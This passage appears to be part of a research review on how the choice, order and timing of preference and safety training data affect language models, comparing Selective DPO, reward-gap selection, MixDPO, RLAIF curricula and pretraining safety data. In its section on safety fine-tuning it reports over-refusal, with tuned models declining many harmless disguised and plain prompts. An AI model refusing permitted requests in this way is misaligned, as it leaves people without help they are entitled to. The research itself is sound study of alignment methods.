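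This suits helpfulness, where the second-best answer is usually a little worse. It is riskier for safety, because if the two best responses to a harmful prompt are both refusals, the last stage trains the model to make one of them less likely.

Comparing training on three pairs per prompt with single-pair DPO mixes the effect of order with the effects of extra data and reference updates, unless standard DPO is also trained on all three pairs.

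Li and colleagues provide better evidence about order because they compared their curriculum with randomly filled stages. Sorting pairs by distinguishability, which applies Curri-DPO's idea across the whole dataset, beat both random stages and standard DPO, and sorting by prompt complexity as well improved results further. Putting the clearest pairs first therefore seems to help outside Curri-DPO's original setting, but the quality gap between responses is only part of what makes an order good.

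*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies the same idea to image generators. A reward model ranks several images for the same text prompt. Training begins with pairs far apart in the ranking and moves on to closer pairs.

### Dropping the hardest half

In Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss, keep the easiest ones and train the model on them from easy to hard. They kept half of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs.

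They tested the models mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. For each one, a language model judges whether the tested model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Such judges tend to prefer long answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this.

| Model and training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, standard DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
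| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO with LoRA | 25.4% | 27.4% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO with LoRA | 21.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |

These are large gains for a method that only removes data. WPO, the strongest alternative loss Gao and colleagues tried, reached length-controlled win rates of 24.4% on Mistral and 23.1% on Llama, so choosing the pairs helped slightly more than changing the loss. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, since the raw win rate on Mistral rose by 16.4 points and the length-controlled one by 12.0. They list the preference for longer responses as a limitation.

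The AlpacaEval 2 figures are probably a little optimistic for another reason. Gao and colleagues chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing how win rates on the same 805 instructions changed during training, although a different judge scored those earlier runs. They didn't use Arena-Hard to make that choice, and the gains on it are still 6.6 and 8.2 points.

The standard DPO scores in the table come from an earlier paper by other researchers. But Gao and colleagues also ran their own comparison of random, sorted and filtered data. They tuned the learning rate for randomly ordered DPO and reused it for the other conditions, which if anything favours the baseline. Training on the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4% across the four models.

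The drop was larger on UltraFeedback than on Argilla, a set of about 7,000 pairs with cleaner labels. This suggests that wrong labels contribute, even if they are not the main cause.

Gao and colleagues' own explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed what the model can learn. If so, a larger model should use more of them. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla from easy to hard and fitted a parabola to the win rate during training. The peak came after 64% of the data for the smallest model and 81% for the largest.

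A later peak could also mean that the larger model learns more slowly from each step. One experiment on Mistral-7B counts against this, because changing the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the decline. Still, three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a general rule about capacity, and the fitted curve assumes a single smooth peak.

Removing too many pairs also does harm. When Gao and colleagues kept only a small share of the easiest pairs, results got worse again, which they attribute to training on only the simplest examples.

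### Keeping only the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin start from the opposite idea, that pairs on which a model is least certain have the most to teach. To score the pairs, they used a Llama-3 model that had already been through repeated rounds of preference tuning. They then trained a different model, the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

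| Dataset | Size of the 10% subset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 38,500 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 7,700 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 10,000 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Qi, Xu and Jin emphasise that training on the hardest 10% of pairs beat training on the full dataset in 88% of comparisons, or seven out of eight when raw win rates are included. But training on a random 10% also beat the full dataset in four of the eight. On Skywork, more than half of the improvement came from using less data, regardless of which pairs were kept.

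The comparison with random subsets is therefore a better test of whether hard pairs are more useful. The hardest 10% beat the random subsets on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 instructions and a win rate near 18%, the standard error of a single result is about 1.4 points, so the difference on any one dataset is weak evidence. The agreement across all four is stronger evidence, although the comparisons are not fully independent because they use the same instructions.

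The time saving is clearer. On Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting the subset and training on it took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

Qi, Xu and Jin also used the subsets to train reward models, which they tested on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They say the hardest 10% beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their published scores the hardest 10% won in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%. The full data gave the better overall score on three of the four datasets.

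Accuracy fell most on reasoning questions. With Skywork, the full data gave 83.5% accuracy on these, compared with 61.4% for the hardest tenth and 63.4% for a random tenth. So if a skill needs many examples, choosing difficult ones doesn't make up for having fewer.

### Can both be right?

| | Selective DPO | Reward-gap selection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty score | Models trained on the other half of the same dataset | A model aligned earlier, on other data |
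| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% or 60% | Hardest 10% |
| Models trained with DPO | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | One model with 8 billion |
| Main comparison | The full dataset | A random 10% and the full dataset |
| Shared dataset | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |

Qi, Xu and Jin's comparison appears to test Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO directly, but it isn't evidence against that method. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs beat a baseline they call SDPO, and attribute to Gao and colleagues, on every dataset. However, they describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low uncertainty in a reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues' published method uses validation loss and no reward model. Qi, Xu and Jin also limited every selection method to 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% and found that keeping too little made the results worse.

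If the description is accurate, this baseline is close to a test of training on the easiest tenth of pairs. Its length-controlled win rate matched that of a random tenth on SHP and was 0.5 to 2.1 points lower on the other three datasets. That fits Gao and colleagues' observation that a training set can be too easy.

The results also agree about the other extreme. Qi, Xu and Jin varied the share of SHP that they kept, always starting with the hardest pairs, and trained a reward model on each subset:

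| Share of SHP kept, hardest first | RewardBench accuracy, overall | RewardBench accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| 30% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 69.9% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 70.1% | 79.1% |

They conclude that 10% to 15% is the best share to keep. But overall scores vary by no more than 1.3 points from 10% upwards, so the exact share makes little difference in that range. The result also comes from a single dataset, and from reward models rather than models trained with DPO.

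The result at 5% is more striking. The subsets are nested, so the 10% subset only adds the next-hardest 5% to the hardest 5%, and this raised the safety score by nearly 19 points.

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 random pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for an overall score of 70.2%. A more likely explanation is that the hardest 5% of SHP contains many pairs with wrong labels or very unusual preferences, because ranking by the signed gap puts such pairs first. Training on a random 5% of SHP would help test this. If this explanation is right, the results support Gao and colleagues' warning about the very hardest pairs.

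On UltraFeedback, though, the two findings conflict. Gao and colleagues saw performance fall once training reached the harder half of the data. If both scores rank the pairs the same way, Qi, Xu and Jin's subset should lie entirely within that half, yet training on it worked better than training on random pairs.

The source of the score could explain this. Some pairs may score as hard under Qi, Xu and Jin's scoring model because they reflect preferences that are consistent in UltraFeedback but not in the scoring model's own training data. A new model could learn a lot from such pairs, and they would count as easy by validation loss because they agree with the rest of UltraFeedback.

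Length may also contribute, because the implicit reward adds up over tokens and long responses can therefore produce more extreme gaps. In Skywork, the chosen responses in the selected pairs averaged 2,198 tokens, against 2,057 in the whole dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin tested this by selecting the longest 10% of pairs instead. The resulting reward model scored 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for a random 10% and 75.9% for their method, so length could account for at most about a quarter of the advantage over random selection.

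The two groups also asked different questions. Gao and colleagues added hard pairs to easy ones, and performance fell. Qi, Xu and Jin compared training on hard pairs alone with training on an equal number of random pairs. Neither experiment shows how useful each part of the ranking is by itself.

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Training on pairs with large gaps gave the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and training on pairs with small gaps gave the lowest.

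Their samples were almost the same size as Qi, Xu and Jin's UltraFeedback subset, so the amount of data can't explain why small gaps hurt in one study and helped in the other. The most obvious difference is what the gap measures. A small rating gap means the annotator saw little difference between the responses, which makes a wrong label more likely, whereas a small reward gap means a particular model hasn't learned the preference, which can happen even when the difference is obvious to a person.

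One experiment could resolve most of this dispute. It would rank the same dataset by each of the three scores, cut each ranking into ten equal slices, and train a separate copy of the same model on each slice for the same number of steps. If the middle slices produced the best models under every score, the dispute would be mostly about where to put the cut-offs.

### Training hard pairs with a different loss

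Pang and colleagues think that discarding hard pairs wastes useful data, and that the problem is applying DPO to them. When two responses are very similar, a DPO step that makes the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. Razin and colleagues observed this effect in refusal training.

Their method, MixDPO, uses a different loss for each kind of pair. With $M$ as the rating gap and $\tau$ as a threshold, the loss for one pair is

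$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta g) & \text{if } M \ge \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) & \text{if } M < \tau \end{cases}$$

The first line is ordinary DPO. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, which has $T$ tokens. The rejected response doesn't appear in the second line, so nothing there lowers its probability, and the chosen response's probability can't fall as a side effect.

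On UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5 rating points, which put 7,387 pairs, or about 12%, in the hard group. They trained on the easy pairs with DPO and then on the hard ones with supervised fine-tuning. The hard group is about the same size as the tenth of the data that Qi, Xu and Jin used alone for DPO.

Switching to supervised fine-tuning also reduces the harm from wrong labels. If two helpful answers have nearly the same rating, the one labelled "chosen" is decent even when the label is wrong, so imitating it does little damage. Given the same wrong label, DPO would teach the model to avoid the better answer.

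Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO outperformed DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks, with the largest gains in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They credit the supervised phase with curbing the overly long answers that preference training tends to produce. The hard pairs themselves may not have helped, since a final round of supervised training on any good responses might also shorten the answers. Running that round on 7,387 randomly chosen pairs would test this.

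They also found that easy-to-hard order beat random order under ordinary DPO, but Gao and colleagues saw little difference between sorted and shuffled pairs once they had removed the hard ones. Both findings could be true if the learning rate falls during training, as it often does. Easy-to-hard order would then place the hard pairs late in training, when updates are smallest, which would limit their harm, and sorting would matter little once those pairs were removed.

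The sizes of the gains are not comparable across these papers. Pang and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% for Llama-3-8B after standard DPO, while Gao and colleagues' table gives 18.2%. Both figures appear to describe the same released model, which Pang and colleagues re-evaluated. This 8.8-point difference is larger than Selective DPO's improvement over that model.

### From helpfulness to refusals

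The best evidence on safety in this research comes from Qi, Xu and Jin's reward models. On the safety questions in RewardBench, the hardest 10% of pairs beat both the full data and a random 10% on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Skywork | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| RLHFlow | 82.2% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

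This advantage is more consistent than the one the same subsets had overall, which suggests that hard pairs contain useful information about safety. But a reward model only has to recognise the safer of two existing responses, and Kumar and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on held-out pairs showed that this ability can be a poor guide to what a model writes.

Gao and colleagues' explanation for why hard pairs do harm doesn't carry over easily to refusals. A small model may be unable to do long arithmetic or translate between two unfamiliar languages, however many examples it sees. But it can easily write a refusal, and only has to learn when to do so. Recognising a blunt request for malware doesn't take judgement that a small model lacks, though some borderline requests may.

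"Hard" also means something different in safety tuning. By the preference alignment margin, a pair tends to count as hard when the model complies with the request before tuning. A developer who followed Gao and colleagues' advice to drop the hardest half would remove many of the prompts on which the model most needs correcting. If those prompts were concentrated in a few types of harm, the model might get almost no training on those types.

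Such a loss would barely lower scores on helpfulness benchmarks, because they average over ordinary requests, and a model that answers 2% of them badly still scores well. But an attacker can look for that 2% and send only those requests.

Kumar and colleagues also got good results with hard pairs. Their Staged-Competence schedule trains only on the hardest third of the data at the end, yet it produced the safest models of the five schedules. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, performance fell as training reached the hard pairs. The data may explain part of the difference, since Kumar and colleagues had already filtered out most pairs in which both responses were safe or both were harmful.

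Pang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made DPO worse on tests of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is closer to safety than general helpfulness is, but these tests don't measure refusal.

MixDPO's approach to hard pairs looks promising for refusals because it directly increases the probability of the safe response. However, it would depend more on clean labels in safety data than in helpfulness data, where a mislabelled response with a close rating is nearly as good as the right one. A mislabelled "safe" response may contain harmful instructions, which supervised fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce. A developer would also need a new way to decide which pairs get the supervised loss, since a safety judge may give nearly every pair the same large rating gap.

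Even where the principle transfers, the share of hard pairs that a model can tolerate could be quite different in Kumar and colleagues' setup. Gao and colleagues trained for one epoch with $\beta = 0.01$, while Kumar and colleagues trained for five with $\beta = 0.1$. For a pair with a log-ratio gap of 30, the gradient weight is 0.43 at the lower value and 0.05 at the higher one. As the gap grows, easy pairs therefore lose their influence much sooner in Kumar and colleagues' setup, and hard pairs make up more of each update.

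LoRA adds to the uncertainty. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, Selective DPO kept most of its advantage over standard DPO on Mistral, but less than half of its AlpacaEval 2 gain on Llama. Kumar and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so a developer filtering safety pairs by difficulty would have to find the cut-off again by measuring harmful responses directly.

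## What happens when other safety training uses difficulty or timing?

Studies of other safety training have also tested the choice, order and timing of data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) trained models only on the prompts they handled worst. Razin and colleagues removed preference pairs that caused DPO to reduce refusals. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) ordered the preference pairs used to train a reward model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text.

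| Study | Training | What varied | What stayed the same | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Hardest or random half of the prompts, with or without harmless ones | Starting model, prompt pool, target response for each prompt | Selection, although the hardest half also runs from hard to easy |
| Razin and colleagues | DPO | All pairs, or the 5% with the least similar responses | Starting model, loss, learning rate | Selection |
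| Lin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Order of the training stages | The pairs | Ordering |
| Sam and colleagues | Pretraining | Point at which safety data begins | Model size, total amount of text, data sources | Timing, although the amount of safety data also changes |

### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta and colleagues started with 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks that use role-play and similar framings. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the model they planned to train, and used three safety classifiers to label each response. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its responses that at least two classifiers labelled harmful.

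They dropped prompts that never produced a harmful response, because there was nothing to correct, and prompts that always did, because there was no safe response to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each remaining prompt, they chose one of the model's own safe responses at random and used it in every version of the training.

The table shows results after training on half of these prompts. "Disguised" prompts are harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, and "plain" ones are ordinary harmless requests.

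| Model and training | Attack success | Disguised prompts refused | Plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed with disguised prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed with disguised prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | |
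| No extra training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed with disguised prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed with disguised prompts | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training only on harmful prompts stopped most of the attacks, but the models also refused most of the harmless disguised prompts and about a third or more of the harmless plain ones. Training on the random half caused about as much over-refusal as training on the hardest half, so difficulty was not the main cause. The models had probably learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found almost no over-refusal on XSTest, but its short questions would not reveal this problem.

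Part of the smaller model's improvement may not come from the harmful prompts. When Gupta and colleagues trained it on the same number of plain harmless prompts instead, attack success still fell from 20.1% to 11.8%. The same control didn't help the larger model.

To reduce over-refusal, they alternated the harmful prompts with disguised ones, paired with responses in which the model had complied. This cut refusals of plain prompts by roughly half or more and also reduced refusals of disguised prompts, but attack success rose by 2 to 6 points. Every mixed model let through more attacks than its unmixed counterpart, so their claim that the mixed models are strictly better trade-offs depends on how one weighs over-refusal against successful attacks.

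In the mixed training, choosing the hardest half instead of a random half lowered attack success by about 3 points on both models and raised refusals of disguised prompts by 19 points on the larger model and 14 on the smaller one. A developer could make a similar trade by keeping the random prompts and adding fewer disguised ones. Linear interpolation between the two random-half results for the larger model gives a refusal rate of about 58% on disguised prompts at an attack success rate of 5.1%, compared with 49% for the hardest half. On a second test set, WildGuardMix, the same calculation gives 55%, compared with 51%.

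The hardest prompts therefore look slightly better than this alternative. But the first few disguised prompts may remove more over-refusal than later ones. If so, the straight line overstates the disadvantage of using random prompts, and the advantage of the hardest prompts could be smaller or disappear.

These results seem to favour the opposite of an easy-first curriculum, but "hardest" means something different here. For the larger model, the hardest half includes any prompt that produced a harmful response at least 9.4% of the time. The average rate for that half, estimated from the midpoints of the published difficulty ranges, is about 38%, so a single sampled response would be safe about 62% of the time. Kumar and colleagues base their margin on a single response, so they could count many of these prompts as easy. Conversely, an abliterated model might answer some prompts harmfully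 all 64 times, and Gupta and colleagues would drop those.

They also didn't test the easiest half or an easy-to-hard order. The random half contains about half of the hardest prompts, so it differs less from the hardest half than the easiest half would. The hardest half also ran from hard to easy, so its advantage could come partly from the order. Training on those same prompts in shuffled order would separate the effect of order from the effect of prompt selection, ideally with several seeds, since the published settings list only one.

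*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also selects the examples that most need correcting, for models that write out their reasoning before answering. It finds that an internal signal of refusal can stay high during the reasoning and then drop sharply just before the answer. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest drop improved safety about as much as fine-tuning on examples chosen by a language-model judge. This is further evidence that a small, targeted dataset can be enough, but the paper doesn't compare training orders either.

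### Pairs that make DPO reduce refusals

The pairs that Razin and colleagues removed were harmful because their two responses were too similar. Training on such pairs can make DPO lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect the researchers call *likelihood displacement*. This may do no harm if the probability moves to another refusal, but it is dangerous if it moves to a harmful answer.

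The mechanism is easiest to see with one-word responses. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each possible next token $z$ by multiplying this vector with the token's own vector, $W_z$. If training adjusts only the hidden vector, a small DPO step changes the score of $z$ in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

Suppose the chosen response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". In this invented example, the first number in each vector represents how negative the word is:

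| Token | Vector $W_z$ | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.2) | −0.40 |
| Never | (1.5, −0.3) | −0.90 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.3) | +0.65 |

The scores of "No" and "Never" both fall, but "Never" falls further, so the gap between them widens as the loss requires. "Never" is the more negative word, so subtracting its vector from the vector for "No" leaves a direction that points towards "Yes".

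Something similar happened when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, on a single prompt with these two responses. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40. But by step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which is a different token with the same meaning. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite answer, at least temporarily.

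For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The version they use for filtering corrects for length:

$$\bar h^+ \cdot \bar h^- - \lVert \bar h^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the averages of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on general preference data, the original score, which has no length correction, correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much probability their chosen responses lost, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not.

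In the refusal experiment, each model wrote two responses to prompts from SorryBench. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and by 41 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

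Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs with two non-refusals. The drop therefore can't be due only to pairs with two refusals, which teach the model to make one of the refusals less likely.

The remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. This raised the refusal rate above its starting level, and by more than adding a supervised loss on the chosen response did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

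The filtered dataset was 5% of about 370 training prompts, or around 18 pairs, which is less than one batch of 32. With the single epoch in the listed settings, that could mean one update, compared with about 12 on the full data. Fewer updates could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would be a useful control.

The pairs that survived the filter mostly had one refusal and one non-refusal. A judge can find such pairs directly, as in Kumar and colleagues' data cleaning. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled pairs of this kind, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not fall. Likelihood displacement therefore probably explains little of the difference between Kumar and colleagues' schedules.

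It matters more for a developer who applies a curriculum to uncleaned data. Sorting pairs by the gap between their responses would put many of the most similar pairs last, so training would end on the pairs most likely to reduce refusals. Filtering out those pairs would prevent this damage.

Filtering can worsen performance elsewhere. When Pang and colleagues used CHES scores to filter the general preference dataset UltraFeedback, training on 50% of its pairs gave a lower win rate than training on 90%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical problem for DPO and similar methods.

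### Ordering the pairs for a reward model

Lin and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a version of RLHF in which a language model, instead of a person, compares the responses. Their curriculum applies only to the reward model.

They first tested whether hard pairs have worse labels. They took pairs of summaries for which people had recorded both a preference and their confidence in it, and asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose the better summary. The model agreed with people less often when people were less confident. This supports the concern that pairs ranked as hard have more wrong labels, at least when "hard" means that the two responses are close in quality.

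They generated pairs of known difficulty instead of scoring existing ones. For an easy pair, they prompted a model to write one good response and one bad one. For a hard pair, they sampled two responses without this guidance and used Llama-3.3-70B to pick the better one. Intermediate pairs combined a guided response with an unguided one. The easy and intermediate pairs didn't need separate labels, because the prompts determined which response should be better. GPT-4o's labels differed from these assumed labels for between 1% and 12% of the intermediate harmlessness pairs, depending on the model and pair type.

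The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the final model's response less harmful than the starting model's. The first three rows use the same pairs:

| Reward model training | Gemma-1-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Stages in random order | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Hard to easy | 82% | 80% | 89% |
| Unguided pairs only, no curriculum | 83% | 88% | 91% |

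Easy-to-hard order beat random order by 6 or 7 points on every model. Each rate comes from 1,000 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about a point. The mixture of pairs doesn't seem to explain the gain, because training on the same mixture with its stages in random order did no better on average than training on unguided pairs alone. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that order can matter for harmlessness.

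However, the random order shuffled whole stages, not individual pairs, so a reward model could still train on one kind of pair for a long time and forget what it learned from another. The experiment lacks a comparison with ordinary training on the same mixture, with all the pairs shuffled together.

The easy-to-hard curriculum ends with unguided responses, the kind the reward model scores during reinforcement learning. The reversed curriculum ends with deliberately good and bad responses, which resemble those responses less closely. Ending on the most relevant data might produce the same pattern even if difficulty had no effect.

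Sorting only the unguided pairs avoids this problem, and the gains were less consistent. When Lin and colleagues sorted them by scores from the reward model being trained, the harmlessness win rate rose by 7 points for Gemma, 1 for Llama and 2 for Qwen. Sorting by an external reward model's scores raised it by 5 points for Gemma but lowered it by 3 for Llama and 1 for Qwen. As in DPO, the result depends on how one measures difficulty.

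Unlike Staged-Competence, this curriculum didn't reduce general knowledge. Llama-3-8B scored 68.2% on MMLU before training, 66.8% after conventional RLAIF and 68.3% with the curriculum. A win on harmlessness means only that one response was more acceptable than another, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measures refusals more directly, using harmful and harmless Arabic prompts. It compares data orderings in supervised fine-tuning and finds that order has no effect. Order may therefore matter for a reward model but not for a model that imitates safe responses.

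### Adding safety data earlier or later

All the methods so far apply safety training to a model that has finished pretraining. Sam and colleagues asked when safety data should enter pretraining itself. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model used safety data from the start. The others started on text filtered to remove harmful documents and switched to safety data after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

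The safety data presented harmful material in a safer form. Some documents explained why the behaviour they described was dangerous, and others were rewritten as conversations in which an assistant refused. One version of the experiment also marked harmful text with a special tag.

That tag makes a second way of generating answers possible. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the model's most likely options. SafeBeam instead develops several candidate answers at once and discards those for which the model gives a high probability to the harmful-content tag. The best time to start depended on which method the model used:

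| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model that never saw safety data was the least safe after pretraining, so removing harmful text wasn't enough by itself. Starting early didn't obviously reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that started at 0% and between 35.6% and 36.7% for the others.

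Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. SafeBeam, by contrast, depends on a reliable link between harmful text and the tag, which longer exposure could strengthen. They regard both explanations as hypotheses, and the GCG results don't fit the second one well because SafeBeam did better there with a later start.

Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while the models that started at 20% and 60% did so for 480 billion and 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, because more safety data didn't consistently produce safer models. However, a moderate amount could still be best regardless of timing. Giving every model the same 240 billion tokens of the modified mixture,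 at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, would test timing separately from quantity.
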